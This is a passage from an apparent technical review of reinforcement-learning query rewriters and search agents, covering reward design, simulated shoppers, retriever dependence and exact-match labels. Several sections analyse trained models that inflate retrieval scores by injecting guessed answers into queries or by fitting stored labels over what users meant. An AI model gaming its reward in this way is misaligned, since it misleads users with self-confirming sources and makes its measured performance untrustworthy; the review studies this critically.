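reward = α × score against the query + (1 − α) × score against a reference rewrite

Word overlap would be a poor measure of a rewrite's quality. If a shopper wants Sennheiser headphones with a microphone, the query "sony headphones attached with microphone" shares nearly every word with a good rewrite but names the wrong brand.

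Ordinary RL also suits this task poorly because a model gets the highest expected reward by always writing the single best rewrite. In early runs, the model became nearly deterministic and so covered few keywords. Mohankumar's team therefore had it write 20 different rewrites per query and trained it on their total reward, comparing each rewrite's reward with the average of the other 19. GRPO later used a similar comparison within a group.

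CLOVER added an average of 3.13 new, good keywords per query, fewer than the 3.84 that a supervised model found with a search method designed for variety. But an average of 2.16 of CLOVER's keywords were ones that no supervised version had found.

The live test ran for more than two weeks. The changes apply only to ads that Bing matched through such variants.

| Language | Clicks | Revenue | Defects |
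|---|---|---|---|
| English | +17.8% | +26.1% | −9.5% |
| French and German | +7.9% | +16.5% | −18.5% |

Defects are query-keyword pairs that human judges labelled as bad. These figures are the strongest evidence in this area that a rewriter can increase earnings without producing less relevant keywords, because people checked the live pairs. The evaluation model still accepted some odd rewrites from CLOVER, such as "most compact car seat" for "best compact car" and "headache concussion" for "consistent headache".

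Revenue rose faster than clicks, so each click brought in 7 to 8% more, although the reward didn't include revenue. This may be because the new keywords were more expensive. Some of the extra clicks must have come from showing ads on searches that previously had none, which helps Bing and its advertisers but not necessarily the person searching.

### What a click or a sale rewards

Researchers used clicks to rewrite advertising queries long before language models. *Simrank++* (2007) compares queries through a graph built from the ads that people clicked. Click data still has the same weaknesses. It leaves out products that nobody saw, and a product at the top gets more clicks than an equally suitable one further down. JD's click reward does not correct for the position in which shoppers first saw a product. BEQUE's hit rate avoids part of the problem by counting purchases made outside search,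 but shoppers there had also seen only what Taobao recommended or promoted.

When a rewriter is rewarded for revenue, prices affect which rewrites it learns. *RPM-Oriented Query Rewriting Framework for E-commerce Keyword-Based Sponsored Search* (Chen, Xiao and colleagues, 2019) describes an advertising rewriter for Alibaba, trained on keywords labelled by whether they led to high revenue per thousand ad views. The paper treats this figure as an estimate of both revenue and relevance. But an ad that 1% of viewers click at $2 a click earns $20 per thousand views, the same as an ad that 4% click at 50 cents. Training on this figure therefore doesn't favor the second ad, even though four times as many people clicked it.

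Shops often run several rewrites at once, so they can't tell from a sale which rewrite led to it. *CASI* (2026) addresses this for advertising by replaying stored searches with different subsets of the rewrites and averaging how much each one adds, a calculation called the Shapley value. Suppose rewrites A and B find the same ad, and C finds another of equal value. Removing only A or only B loses no ads, so judging each rewrite by the effect of removing it would give both no credit. The Shapley value credits A and B with half an ad each and C with a whole one.

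### Waiting to see what the user does next

A click shows that someone was curious, and what the person does afterwards may say more. Bodigutla (2021), in *High Quality Related Search Query Suggestions using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model for LinkedIn that suggests what to search for next. Its reward is 1 if the rest of the search session contains a useful action, such as applying for a job, messaging someone or viewing a result for at least five seconds. Otherwise,

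reward = word overlap with the previous query − η × (1 − naturalness)

Naturalness is a second model's estimate of how likely a real person is to type the suggestion, and η sets the strength of the penalty. With η at 1, a suggestion with an overlap of 0.5 and a naturalness of 0.9 scores 0.4. A garbled one with the same overlap and a naturalness of 0.2 scores −0.3.

Counting the rest of the session instead of only the next action raised the share of positive signals by 11 percentage points, which gives RL more to learn from. The trained model repeated words less often (0.40% of cases against 2.21%), and its six suggestions were nearly always different from one another. A suggestion matched a query from a successful session in 11.55% of cases, up from 11.08%.

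All of this comes from old logs. A suggestion scored well if people who had typed that query went on to do something useful. Bodigutla did not show the suggestions to users, so the experiment can't show whether a query helps people or is typed mostly by people who would have succeeded anyway.

### Training on simulated shoppers

A shop can test only a limited number of rewrites on real shoppers, and a rare query may take weeks to get a click. Some teams therefore simulate shoppers with language models.

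*RL-based Query Rewriting with Distilled LLM for online E-Commerce Systems* distils a large model into MiniELM, a small rewriter that could run while the shopper waits, and then trains it with DPO. MiniELM writes two rewrites of each query, and the offline search engine retrieves products for both. A judge model, an eight-billion-parameter Llama, simulates a shopper with a given age, gender, income and taste, and predicts what that shopper would do. These predictions, together with scores for relevance and variety, determine which rewrite DPO should prefer.

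With a Llama-based rewriter, MiniELM's simulated click score rose from 0.513 to 0.533 and its purchase score from 0.468 to 0.503. Each score is the number of predicted actions divided by the number of products listed, so the simulated shopper appears to buy about half of the products on the page, far more than a real shopper would. The model that simulates the shopper supplied both the training signal and the final scores, so the gains mainly show that MiniELM learned to write queries that this model scores highly.

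During training, "red necklace" became "affordable red necklaces for women", which narrows the search to a price range and a sex that the shopper never mentioned. The paper nevertheless treats such additions as generic and harmless.

Handa and colleagues tested their simulated shoppers against people. Five copies of Gemini, with different randomness settings, look at the first page of Etsy results for a rewritten query, rate each product as irrelevant (−1), partly relevant (0) or fully relevant (1), and choose what to buy. The score is

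score = 0.5 × average rating of the top ten + 0.4 × average rating of the page + 0.1 × (1 − exp(−0.02 × amount spent))

The last term gives a small reward for expensive purchases. Spending 100 instead of 50 adds about 0.02 to the score, less than half the gain from replacing a partly relevant product in the top ten with a fully relevant one. The team used a genetic algorithm instead of RL, repeatedly combining and altering the best rewrites. This raised the average score from 0.610 for the shoppers' own queries to 0.744. Having Gemini write eight rewrites and keeping the one that scored best with the simulated shoppers gave 0.720, so most of the gain came from choosing among several rewrites.

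On 287 queries, the simulated shoppers' relevance scores had a correlation of 0.552 with those of human annotators, about the same as the correlation between two humans (0.532). The simulated shoppers also preferred products near the top of the page, gave lower scores to new products with few reviews, and missed details hidden in drop-down menus. Handa's team sees the preference for the top of the page as realistic, and it may be, but it also carries the position bias of real clicks into the simulation. MiniELM's training gives simulated shoppers personalities, which Handa's team avoided because even harmless traits led to discriminatory choices.

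Newer simulators start from records of real people. *Customer-R1* (2025) bases each simulated shopper on a real person's survey and interview answers and rewards the model for predicting that person's actual next action, with extra credit for harder actions. *Towards Faithful Simulation of Human Shopping Behavior* (2026) argues that matching individual steps isn't enough, and rewards the model for how closely a whole browsing session resembles the real one. It gives credit for choosing the right product category, since a shopper might reasonably have bought a different item. In *SimRec* (2026), the simulated shopper points out one or two missing requirements to the system so that it can search again.

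A rewriter trained against such a simulator could learn from thousands of simulated sessions for a query that real shoppers typed only twice. But the recorded shoppers chose from pages that the shop had already arranged, so the simulator has the least data when a rewrite brings up products that those pages never showed.

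## What do trained models learn about the search engine they use?

A shop's query rewriter only has to work with that shop's search engine. Other rewriters and agents may have to keep working after a company replaces its retriever or adds new documents. After such a change, a model should keep most of its advantage if it has learned to phrase questions well, but could lose it if it has learned the quirks of one engine.

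### Word search gains much more than vector search

Jiang and colleagues trained and tested DeepRetrieval on eight document collections, with BM25 and with a dense retriever. The table shows NDCG@10, out of 100, for the user's own query and for rewrites by the same three-billion-parameter model before and after RL. NFCorpus contains biomedical questions, SciFact scientific claims, and MS MARCO web searches. The last three rows are slices of MS MARCO.

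| Collection | BM25: user's query | BM25: untrained | BM25: trained | Dense: user's query | Dense: untrained | Dense: trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NFCorpus | 14.7 | 29.2 | 34.0 | 37.0 | 32.4 | 37.7 |
| FEVER | 44.2 | 46.7 | 66.4 | 82.5 | 69.9 | 84.1 |
| HotpotQA | 61.1 | 48.3 | 63.1 | 70.0 | 62.0 | 70.1 |
| SciFact | 57.3 | 63.8 | 64.6 | 64.5 | 62.1 | 66.4 |
| MS MARCO | 44.8 | 23.0 | 53.1 | 70.4 | 60.0 | 70.4 |
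| Health slice | 32.5 | 22.7 | 34.7 | 32.4 | 24.3 | 32.5 |
| Science slice | 38.8 | 25.9 | 41.1 | 31.1 | 27.6 | 36.1 |
| Technology slice | 51.3 | 43.0 | 53.8 | 49.8 | 45.0 | 52.3 |

On NFCorpus, the trained rewriter more than doubled BM25's score but raised the dense retriever's by only 0.7 points. Across the eight collections, it improved on the user's own query by an average of 8.3 points with BM25 and 1.5 with the dense retriever. A dense retriever already matches words with similar meanings, so rewriting the query helps it less.

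Jiang's team gives another reason for the small gains. The dense retriever used for FEVER, HotpotQA and MS MARCO had been trained on questions from those collections, so it was probably already close to its best on them. This can't be the whole explanation, because gains on the other five collections averaged only 2.0 points, and those on NFCorpus and the health slice were below one point.

### Learning not to spoil a good query

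On NFCorpus, the untrained model's rewrites already raised BM25's score by 14.5 points, and training added only 4.8 more. On MS MARCO, the untrained rewrites nearly halved BM25's score, and training turned that loss into a gain of 8.3 points, although the test had only 43 queries.

With the dense retriever, the untrained model's rewrites lowered the score on every collection. Jiang's team also prompted five larger models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, each with and without reasoning. Of their 80 scores with dense retrievers, 69 were lower than the score for the user's own query. Jiang and colleagues think these rewrites no longer resembled the questions the retriever had been trained on.

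In one HotpotQA example, the question is "Who is older, Annie Morton or Terry Richardson?" The trained rewriter leaves it unchanged, and searching with it returns both relevant pages, at ranks 1 and 4. GPT-4o's rewrite asks for each person's "birth date or age" and adds "compare ages". Searching with that version returns neither page, and the top result is about a woman who lived to 111.

The prompt for dense retrieval lets the model copy the question, because it tells the model to keep the original query and expand it only if that would help. On HotpotQA, MS MARCO and the health slice, the trained model scored within 0.1 points of the plain query, which is consistent with it often copying the question. Leaving a good query alone is useful to learn, but a system with no rewriter would have done just as well on those collections.

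### What the trained queries look like

With BM25, the model learned to write some odd queries. For the FEVER claim "Ron Dennis is unemployed," the relevant page is the Wikipedia article on Ron Dennis, a motor-racing executive. Searching with the claim itself returns a sitcom with an unemployed character and several pages about unemployment. GPT-4o's query gives the name once, followed by nine ways of saying "unemployed", and it also finds only pages about jobs. The trained model's query is "Ron Dennis IS-A person AND Ron Dennis IS-A employed", joined by OR to the same condition ending in "unemployed".

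The query returned the right article first, although its logic is wrong and it has an extra bracket. It contains the name four times. BM25 adds up a score for each word in the query, and in common implementations a repeated word counts each time, so the repetition gives the name more weight than "unemployed". PubMed ignores such repetition.

This looks like a habit learned to suit BM25, since a person would be unlikely to write such a query and a different engine might handle it badly. But one example can't show how common the habit is.

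The instructions also partly determined the form of the queries. The prompts for BM25 call for AND, OR and parentheses, and those for dense retrieval for the original question plus any useful additions. The two sets of trained queries would therefore have looked different even if the model had learned nothing about either retriever from the rewards. The starting model matters too, since the Llama model wrote shorter PubMed queries.

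#### A reward for short, varied queries

Designers can also reward the form directly instead of leaving it to the search results. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *SE-Search*, argue that agents rewarded only for their answers tend to write overly long queries and repeat themselves. Their reward counts the "atomic" queries in an attempt. To count, a query must have 20 to 120 characters and differ enough from an earlier one. The measure of likeness is

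similarity = 2 × characters in matching stretches ÷ total characters in both queries

and a pair passes if the result is at most 0.3. Take two of the earlier queries about the invented bridge, *Kelver Bridge designer* and *who designed the Kelver Bridge*. They share a stretch of 13 characters and have 52 in total, so their similarity is 0.5 and the second adds nothing to the count.

With *n* counted queries and a limit of five searches, the reward is

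query reward = −max(1, *n*) if the answer is right, min(5, *n*) if it is wrong

So an agent that is getting a question right loses a little reward for each extra search, and one that is getting it wrong gains a little for trying something new. This reward has a weight of only 0.01, which shrinks to zero over the first 150 training steps, so it guides the agent early in training, and after that the reward depends only on the answer.

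Li's team added the reward to a three-billion-parameter agent that also kept notes on what it had found. Average exact match over seven question sets rose from 0.363 to 0.394. Half of that gain came from Bamboogle, where the agent answered about 14 more of the 125 questions correctly. Scores on the other six sets rose by an average of 1.7 points, with almost all of the gain on two sets of multi-step questions.

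The rules are also crude. *Ada Morrow engineer education* and *Ada Morrow engineer birthplace* are searches for different facts, but their similarity is about 0.7. A search for the film title *Garbage Warrior* is too short to count. This reward teaches the agent its designers' idea of a good query, which may not suit the engine.

### Learning from results or from good examples

Database search gives the clearest comparison between RL and copying. The model receives a question and a description of the database's tables and columns, and writes a query in SQL, the standard database language. RL rewards the model based on whether the query returns the expected data. On the harder benchmark, BIRD, Jiang's team added 0.3 to the reward for any query that ran without an error, because the model otherwise learned poorly at the start.

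The SFT models learned to copy SQL written by people and reasoning written by GPT-4o. The table shows the percentage of test questions for which the query returned the right data. The coding model is the one whose trained scores appeared earlier. The general model is another version of Qwen2.5, also with three billion parameters. Both models reason before writing the query.

| Training | General model, BIRD | General model, Spider | Coding model, BIRD | Coding model, Spider |
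|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.8 | 55.1 | 33.6 | 54.5 |
| SFT | 37.3 | 60.9 | 46.2 | 66.9 |
| RL | 41.4 | 68.8 | 49.0 | 74.9 |
| SFT, then RL | 44.0 | 70.3 | 50.5 | 74.3 |

RL beat SFT in all four columns, by 3 to 8 points. Jiang and colleagues suggest that even good human queries are not necessarily the best ones to learn from. The form of the reward probably matters too. Many different SQL queries return the same data, and SFT trains the model towards one of them, while RL rewards any that work.

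RL saved labelling effort in literature search but not here. Computing its reward requires the expected data, and somebody had to write a correct query to produce them.

When RL started from the SFT model, the general model answered about 40 more questions correctly on BIRD and 33 more on Spider. The coding model answered 23 more correctly on BIRD but 11 fewer on Spider. Jiang's team concludes that examples are most useful when the model lacks the skill to explore on its own. The results fit that conclusion, but the differences are small enough that another set of training runs might change the pattern. The team trained the SFT model for only one pass over the examples, because a model that had memorised them would explore less.

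The trained coding model slightly outscored GPT-4o on Spider, which got 73.5%, but GPT-4o was still well ahead on BIRD, with 55.9%.

### Letting the model choose how to search

In most of these systems, the designer picks the retriever and the model adapts the wording of its queries to it. Kim and colleagues instead trained agents that write short programs, so the agents can also pick the search method. The prompt describes vector search as best for paraphrased or conceptual questions and word search as best for exact names, numbers and dates. It also gives example programs, one of which fetches 20 documents with each method, merges the two lists, reranks the result and prints the best three.

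The table shows average exact match over seven question sets as the team gave the agents more options.

| What the agent could use | 4B model | 8B model |
|---|---|---|
| Dense retriever only | 0.473 | 0.485 |
| Dense retriever and BM25 | 0.478 | 0.491 |
| Both, with merging and reranking | 0.487 | 0.522 |
| The same, with fine-tuning on altered programs | 0.515 | 0.531 |

Choosing between keyword search and vector search added only about half a point, which could be chance. Merging and reranking added 3.1 points for the larger model and 0.9 for the smaller one. The reranker needed extra hardware, running on a second machine with eight graphics cards during training.

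The agents also did little choosing between retrieval methods. Kim's team counted how many attempts used each method at least once. After step 200, more than 99% used the dense retriever in every setting. By the end of training, nearly all of the 8B model's attempts also used BM25 and reranking. The model used the same combination of methods for almost every question, although it could still vary the queries and the number of documents.

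Which retrieval methods the model used depended on how it was trained. When the 4B model trained only on Natural Questions, it soon relied mostly on the dense retriever. When training also included HotpotQA's multi-step questions, it used BM25 and reranking for almost every question, even the same one-step questions from Natural Questions. Changing the examples in the prompt also changed which methods the model adopted and when. If the model rarely tries a method early in training, it may stop using it before receiving enough reward to reinforce it.

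The fine-tuning on altered programs was meant to fix this. An automatic procedure could change the search method (vectors, words or both), the number of documents to fetch (five settings) and the number to keep after reranking (five settings). This gives up to 75 variants for each choice of queries, before the procedure excludes invalid ones. It tried the variants most like the original first and kept one that retrieved enough evidence.

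Fine-tuning on these variants raised the 4B model's exact match by 1.6 points on Natural Questions and 2.1 on HotpotQA before RL resumed. The variants used the model's own queries, so the gain came mainly from better search methods that it had underused.

Programs helped most on questions about a whole collection. GlobalQA includes questions about which documents with a given attribute are the most recent, and an agent that reads three passages at a time can't read enough documents to answer them. The 8B agent that wrote programs scored an F1 of 19.1 out of 100, compared with 13.6 for Search-R1 and 12.1 for MARAG-R1, an agent that calls word search and vector search as separate tools. It usually needed only one program per question, whereas the other two searched at least twice. All three scores are low, and the program-writing agent scored only 6 on counting questions.

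### What carries over to a new engine or collection

Training usually carries over to new questions. Kim's agents trained on Natural Questions and HotpotQA. The 4B agent beat Search-R1 by 4.4 points on those two datasets and by 4.6 on five it had not trained on, and the 8B agent beat it by 3.9 and 3.6 points. All seven tests used the same retrievers and the same copy of Wikipedia, so only the questions were new.

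The SQL results are a harder test because all the gains were on databases that the model had not seen in training. But SQL means the same thing in every database, and the prompt describes the new tables. The model gets no such description of how a text search engine ranks documents.

After removing training questions with missing evidence, Zhao and colleagues found that agents trained on the 2018 copy of Wikipedia and tested on the completed one scored within about one point of agents trained on the completed copy. This held for all four training methods, and with two of them the agents that had changed copies scored slightly higher. The change was mild, though, because the two copies share most of their articles and the retriever stayed the same.

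A few results described earlier involve larger changes between training and testing. On medical questions, the *s3* searcher kept some of its lead over plain retrieval, while Search-R1 lost its lead. The rewriter from Ma's team was trained on full web pages but also helped with short extracts. Coelho's agents trained on a stored web snapshot and did well on live search, but there were no agents trained on live search for comparison, so it is unknown how much performance they lost in the switch.

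The most direct test would be to train a rewriter with BM25, run it with a dense retriever, and compare it with one trained for the dense retriever from the start. The comparisons in *DeepRetrieval* instead use a rewriter trained separately for each retriever. Jiang's team calls the method "retriever-agnostic", which is fair in the sense that the same training procedure works with both kinds of retriever, but this doesn't show that a single trained model would work with both.

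The evidence so far suggests that search agents learn more general skills than query rewriters do. Much of an agent's improvement comes from using the search format correctly, searching again when the evidence is incomplete and giving a short answer, all of which depend little on the engine. In Zhao's experiments, most of the training methods did not improve the individual queries. A rewriter can improve results only through its queries, and the best wording depends on whether the engine counts words, compares vectors or applies Boolean conditions, and on what the engine was trained on.

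A company that replaces its search engine should therefore expect to retrain its rewriter, or at least to test whether the rewrites retrieve better results than users' original queries. This test requires no training and would catch the most common failure in these experiments, in which the rewrite retrieves worse results than the original. Retraining is affordable for models as small as DeepRetrieval and *s3*.

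## Does the training favour queries that fit the expected answer over what the user meant?

Teams usually use the same kind of stored labels to reward rewrites in training and to test whether those rewrites retrieve better results than users' own queries. If the labels don't reflect what people wanted, the training and the test share the same error.

Jiang and colleagues write the retrieval reward in a general form:

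retrieval reward = metric( results of the new query, *I* )

Here *I* stands for "the available information about the query intent" or the criteria for success. In practice it is a label, which can be the list of relevant documents, the reference answer or the expected data. The user's question only determines which label is used. The reward does not compare the generated query with the question, so the user's intent counts only as far as the label captures it. If two people type the same question for different reasons, the same generated query earns the same reward for both.

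### Who wrote "The Outsider"?

Albert Camus and Stephen King both wrote novels called *The Outsider* in English, and Colin Wilson wrote a work of criticism with that title. Suppose 60% of the people who ask who wrote "The Outsider" mean Camus's novel and the other 40% mean one of the other books, but the label is always Camus. These numbers and the ones below are invented. The model in training tries two queries:

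- *The Outsider Albert Camus novel* always finds the page on Camus's book and never finds the others.
- *The Outsider book author* finds the page on any one of the books 80% of the time.

| Query | People served | Reward if the label is always Camus | Reward if labels follow what each person meant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names Camus | 60% | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Neutral | 80% | 0.8 | 0.8 |

With the fixed label, training picks the query that names Camus, which serves fewer people than the neutral query. It would pick the neutral query if the labels followed what each person meant, even with the same model, search engine and users.

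The harm depends on how evenly the meanings are split. If 90% of people meant Camus, naming him would serve more people than the neutral query would, so the fixed label would lead to the right choice. A fixed label favours the guess whenever the neutral query sometimes fails, but the guess serves more people only if the share who mean the labelled book is larger than the neutral query's success rate.

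Accepting several answers doesn't fix this, because the answer-matching reward in *DeepRetrieval* needs a match with just one of them. The Camus query would still get full marks if the label listed all three authors. For a real question about who did the music for "the new blade runner film", the accepted answers are Hans Zimmer and Benjamin Wallfisch. A query that finds only one of the two composers gets the same reward as one that finds both.

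The model could also ask which book the person means. That reply scores 0 under exact match (EM) because a question never equals the reference answer, so guessing the most common meaning has a higher expected reward.

### One law per question

The labels in *Think Then Rewrite* show how training can favour the expected answer over what the user meant. Li and colleagues took real legal questions from a consultation service. A question there may involve several laws, but they kept only the first substantive article for each question and based the rewriter's recall reward on finding it.

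In one example, a person writes that they have been married for nine years but got a fake marriage certificate, and asks about the legal liabilities. The label is Article 280 of China's Criminal Law, on forging official documents. The trained rewriter produced the query "What is the criminal liability for forging and selling state organ documents?", which retrieved that article. A competing method produced a query about an article of the Civil Code and failed to retrieve Article 280.

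Li's team presents this as a success because the rewriter recognised that forgery is a crime. That is a fair reading of a question about liabilities. But the person may be a deceived spouse who wants to know whether the marriage is valid, in which case civil law could matter more. The rewrite also leaves out the marriage and adds selling, which the person never mentioned.

The earlier example about stolen company data has a similar gap. Before writing its query, the rewriter reasons about "core data taken by employee", although the question doesn't mention an employee. The query then leads to the article on trade secrets, which is the labelled answer. Li and colleagues treat Article 285, on breaking into computer systems to obtain data, as the wrong result. But if an outside hacker took the data, the user might need Article 285.

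The paper starts from a theory that people search without knowing quite what they need, so a system should help them explore their intent. However, its training rewards the model for retrieving one particular document. DeepSeek-R1 had already seen that document when it wrote the example rewrites that guide early training, so the model learns from queries written with knowledge of the expected answer. A user who hasn't settled on one meaning would need a query that allows for several.

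### Guesses written into the query

The clearest measurements of models writing towards the expected answer concern knowledge injection, in which a model adds answers from its own memory to a query. Jiang and colleagues warn that this can artificially inflate retrieval scores. They measured it in four steps:

1. Claude 3.5 Sonnet received the user's question, the rewritten query and the accepted answers.
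2. It looked for words in the query that matched or paraphrased an accepted answer and that nobody could derive from the question alone.
3. If it found any, it deleted them and left the rest of the query unchanged.
4. The team ran both versions of the query and compared the results.

In the example accompanying the instructions, the question is how many people lived in New York City in 2020, and the rewritten query includes "8 million". The accepted answers include "8.25M", so the checker removes the guess and keeps the words about population, residents, the city and the year.

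The table gives results for three question sets, with BM25 as the retriever. The second and third columns show the percentage of questions for which one of the first five passages contained an accepted answer. The last two columns both show the percentage of the trained model's queries that contained an injected answer. There are two because the paper gives one set of rates in its main text and another in its appendix.

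| Question set | Plain question | Trained rewriter | Injected answers, main text | Injected answers, appendix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 43.8 | 57.5 | 22.1 | 33.4 |
| TriviaQA | 66.3 | 73.2 | 41.5 | 56.9 |
| SQuAD | 57.4 | 59.4 | 4.6 | 10.5 |

The appendix rates are 1.4 to 2.3 times as high as those in the main text, so neither set is precise. TriviaQA ranks first and SQuAD last in both.

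Removing the injected answers significantly reduced the rewriter's performance on TriviaQA, and Jiang's team attributes most of its gain there to injection. Performance stayed strong on Natural Questions, so much of the gain there came from other changes, such as better wording. On SQuAD, removing the answers made little difference.

One would expect guessing to help on a trivia collection, because language models already know many of the answers. According to Jiang and colleagues, the model learns the best strategy for each collection. They therefore treat the injection of guessed answers into queries both as something that can inflate scores and as a skill the model has learned to apply where it works.

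Both views can be right, but "works" here means that a passage containing the accepted answer moved up the search results. On TriviaQA, the model often already had the answer and used the search engine to find a passage that repeated it. This is useful if the user wants a source, but it is weak evidence that the model has learned to search for answers it doesn't already have.

The rates also don't show that RL taught the model to guess, because GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had no such training, injected answers into their queries fairly often on SQuAD, where the trained model rarely did. RL seems to have made the model guess more or less often depending on whether guessing earned a reward.

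The habit may shape a query's wording even when the trained rewriter has no guess at the answer. For the question about another term for "the pivot mounting", it wrote "The alternative term for the pivot mounting, which is the pivot mounting". The answer would go after "which is", but the rewriter repeated the term from the question there. This is only one query, so it may be an accident.

### When the guess is wrong

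The checker deletes a guess only if it matches an accepted answer. If the model had written "9 million" for the population of New York, the checker would probably have classed the query as free of injected knowledge. The reported rates therefore include correct guesses but leave out most wrong ones. If the model guessed right two times out of three, a rate of 41.5% would mean that about another 21% of its TriviaQA queries contained a wrong answer.

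A wrong guess can do more damage than a vague query, because a search engine looks for whatever the query contains. For example, the invented Kelver Bridge opened in 1932 on the site of an older bridge. If the model wrongly remembers 1874 and searches for *Kelver Bridge opened 1874*, BM25 favours pages that contain "1874", and the page on the older bridge ranks first. The reader finds the year next to a bridge at the right place and answers 1874, so the user gets a wrong answer with a source that seems to confirm it.

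Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a neutral query finds the right date 70% of the time. A query with a guessed date succeeds 95% of the time when the guess is right and 10% of the time when it is wrong. If three guesses in four are right, the guessing query succeeds about 74% of the time, so training reinforces it. When the neutral query fails, the user mostly gets pages without a date, but when the guessing query fails, the user mostly gets pages that support the wrong one. Answer hit scores both failures equally low, and EM gives 0 to both "1874" and "I don't know".

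*DeepRetrieval*'s experiments don't measure how often the trained model writes queries that fit the expected answer over what the user meant. The closest evidence comes from two prompting methods that Li's team used for comparison. HyDE has a language model write an imaginary document that answers the question, then looks for real documents with similar vectors. Query2doc adds an imaginary document to the user's question and searches with both. Both methods therefore put a guess at the answer into the query. The table gives Recall@10 in percent, with the large model Qwen2.5-turbo writing the documents for both methods.

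| Query | Legal questions | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| User's question | 27.1 | 43.2 |
| HyDE | 37.4 | 37.4 |
| Query2doc | 45.2 | 42.3 |

Imaginary documents helped a lot with law but not with medicine. HyDE, which drops the user's own words, found the right passage for about 13 fewer of the 222 medical questions than the plain question. Query2doc, which keeps them, found it for only about two fewer. This fits the idea that a wrong guess misdirects the search and that the original question limits the damage. Other explanations are possible, though. Li and colleagues suggest that rewriting helps less with medical passages because their structure is more flexible than that of law articles, and an imaginary passage may be harder to make similar to them.

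A guess may be reasonable even if it is scored as wrong. For the question about a month of low-grade fever, Query2doc's imaginary document mentions tumours and brucellosis, an infection, and misses the labelled passage. Li and colleagues describe the trained rewriter's query as cautious and praise it for avoiding a speculative diagnosis. But that query also guesses at causes. The difference is that the labelled passage lists the two diseases it names. Brucellosis can also cause a long fever, and a page about it might have been more useful to a patient who had been drinking unpasteurised milk.

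A reward based on the final answer discourages wrong guesses more than answer hit does, because a guess that misleads the reader loses the reward. The House of Hanover question is consistent with this, since the RL-trained agent looked up the king instead of guessing. But that is one example, and the reward still depends on how often a guess is right across the training questions, so it does little to protect a user with an unusual question.

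### What exact-match labels teach about answers

Exact match works for questions whose answer is a name, a date or a number. It gives almost no guidance for open questions, because two good explanations rarely use the same words. If an agent tries four times to explain what could cause a long fever, all four attempts score 0, and the agent learns nothing from them under GRPO. A team that trains on exact match therefore has to use mostly questions with short answers, so the agent gets little practice in searching for reasons, disagreements or advice.

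Mo and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter Search-R1 agent and compared it with their own agent on four conversational datasets. Their agent also earned rewards for what its searches found and for asking or declining at the right moment. TopiOCQA has short reference answers, and the other three datasets have longer ones. A four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model served as the judge. All scores are out of 100.

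| Conversation set | Search-R1, F1 | Extra rewards, F1 | Search-R1, judge | Extra rewards, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopiOCQA | 37.0 | 40.3 | – | – |
| INSCIT | 9.1 | 30.1 | 57.7 | 58.5 |
| QReCC | 8.6 | 27.4 | 60.3 | 63.6 |
| CORAL | 3.8 | 28.9 | 43.0 | 46.8 |

On the sets with long answers, Search-R1's F1 was 19 to 25 points lower, but the judge's scores differed by less than four points. (The paper also gives a second judge score for Search-R1 on INSCIT, 50.7, in what appears to be the same comparison.) Mo's team attributes the low F1 to the lack of intermediate rewards, but short answers could also explain much of it. If a reference has 30 words and the agent replies with two of them, its F1 is 0.125, even if those two words answer the question. A small judge model may accept such a reply more readily than a person who had asked for an explanation.

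#### Learning the label's mistakes

An exact-match reward also rewards agreement with a label that is wrong or oddly spelled. *ConvMem* (Zhang, Gu et al., 2026) gives an example from a test of reading very long documents. The question asks which filmmaker was known for animation, Lev Yilmaz or Pamela B. Green, and the label is "Levni Yilmaz". MemAgent, a model trained with RL to read a text in pieces while updating its notes, answered "Levni Yilmaz". The paper's own method, which needs no training, answered "Lev Yilmaz", the name used in the question and the text. Exact match scores MemAgent's answer 1 and the other 0. F1 gives "Lev Yilmaz" 0.5, because one of its two words matches.

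Zhang and colleagues call the label a typo and conclude that MemAgent relied on memory instead of the document. Their case is weaker than they suggest because Lev may be short for Levni, which would make the label his full name. MemAgent could also have known the name before RL began. This is a single answer, from an agent that reads a text it is given and doesn't write search queries.

Suppose an agent in training makes four attempts at this question. Three copy "Lev Yilmaz" from the page, and one writes the expected answer, "Levni Yilmaz". With EM as the reward, GRPO gives the three an advantage of −0.58 each and the fourth +1.73, so training discourages the answers that followed the evidence.

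An agent is unlikely to memorise one odd label this way. Search-R1, for instance, made only about 1.5 attempts per training question. It seems more plausible that the agent could learn to prefer its memory over the documents if labels often differ from the documents in the same direction. This could happen when both the labels and the model's memory are older than the documents. The outdated label on the longest-serving Supreme Court justice is an example.

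### Does this matter for ordinary questions?

Most factual questions have one sensible meaning, and a query that correctly guesses the answer then helps a person who wants the answer and a source for it, as well as raising the score. For example, the instructions for Jiang's rewriter include the question "what's the dog's name on tom and jerry", and a query that includes the name Spike is likely to find a page about the right dog sooner. Across Natural Questions, training raised the share of questions with an answer in the first passage from 21.9% to 35.5%, and some of that gain came from correct guesses.

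Background knowledge also makes a rewriter useful. Adding "DDAVP" to a search for desmopressin, or "trade secrets" to a question about stolen data, brings in facts that the user didn't supply. The important distinction is between facts that help to find what the user asked about and facts that settle something the user left open. The Spike query adds only the first kind, while the query about *The Outsider* by Camus adds both.

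People also wrote many of the training questions, so the labels carry some information about what people want. The question about the new *Blade Runner* film reads like something a person would type, but others don't. "Who led the Broncos with 105 receptions?", for example, gives no season and reads as if its writer had an article about one season at hand. When a question is written from a document, its label records what that document contains, and perhaps nobody ever needed the answer.

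Some question sets, such as AmbigNQ, reword questions to remove ambiguity before training starts. This makes the reward more accurate, but the rewriter never trains on the questions where intent is hardest to judge.

The other safeguard is the KL penalty, the only term in *DeepRetrieval*'s objective that links the new query directly to the user's question. It does so because it depends on how likely the original model was to write that query for that question.

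At the 0.001 setting Jiang's team used, though, the penalty is too weak to matter much. Moving the first matching passage from rank 20 to rank 5 adds one point to the reward, and the penalty would cancel that point only if training made the query about 10⁴³⁴ times as probable.

A stronger penalty would keep the model closer to the original, but that may not bring it closer to what the user meant, because the original model's rewrites also reflect its own interpretation of the question. On SQuAD, the original three-billion-parameter model's rewrites put an answer in the first five passages for 46.4% of the questions, compared with 57.4% for the users' own wording.

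### Rewarding faithfulness to the question

The most direct remedy is to score the query, or its results, against the user's question as well as the label. The rewards for JD.com's rewriter and Bing's CLOVER include such a score. However, this can make a rewriter too conservative to find much, as happened when JD's team rewarded relevance alone.

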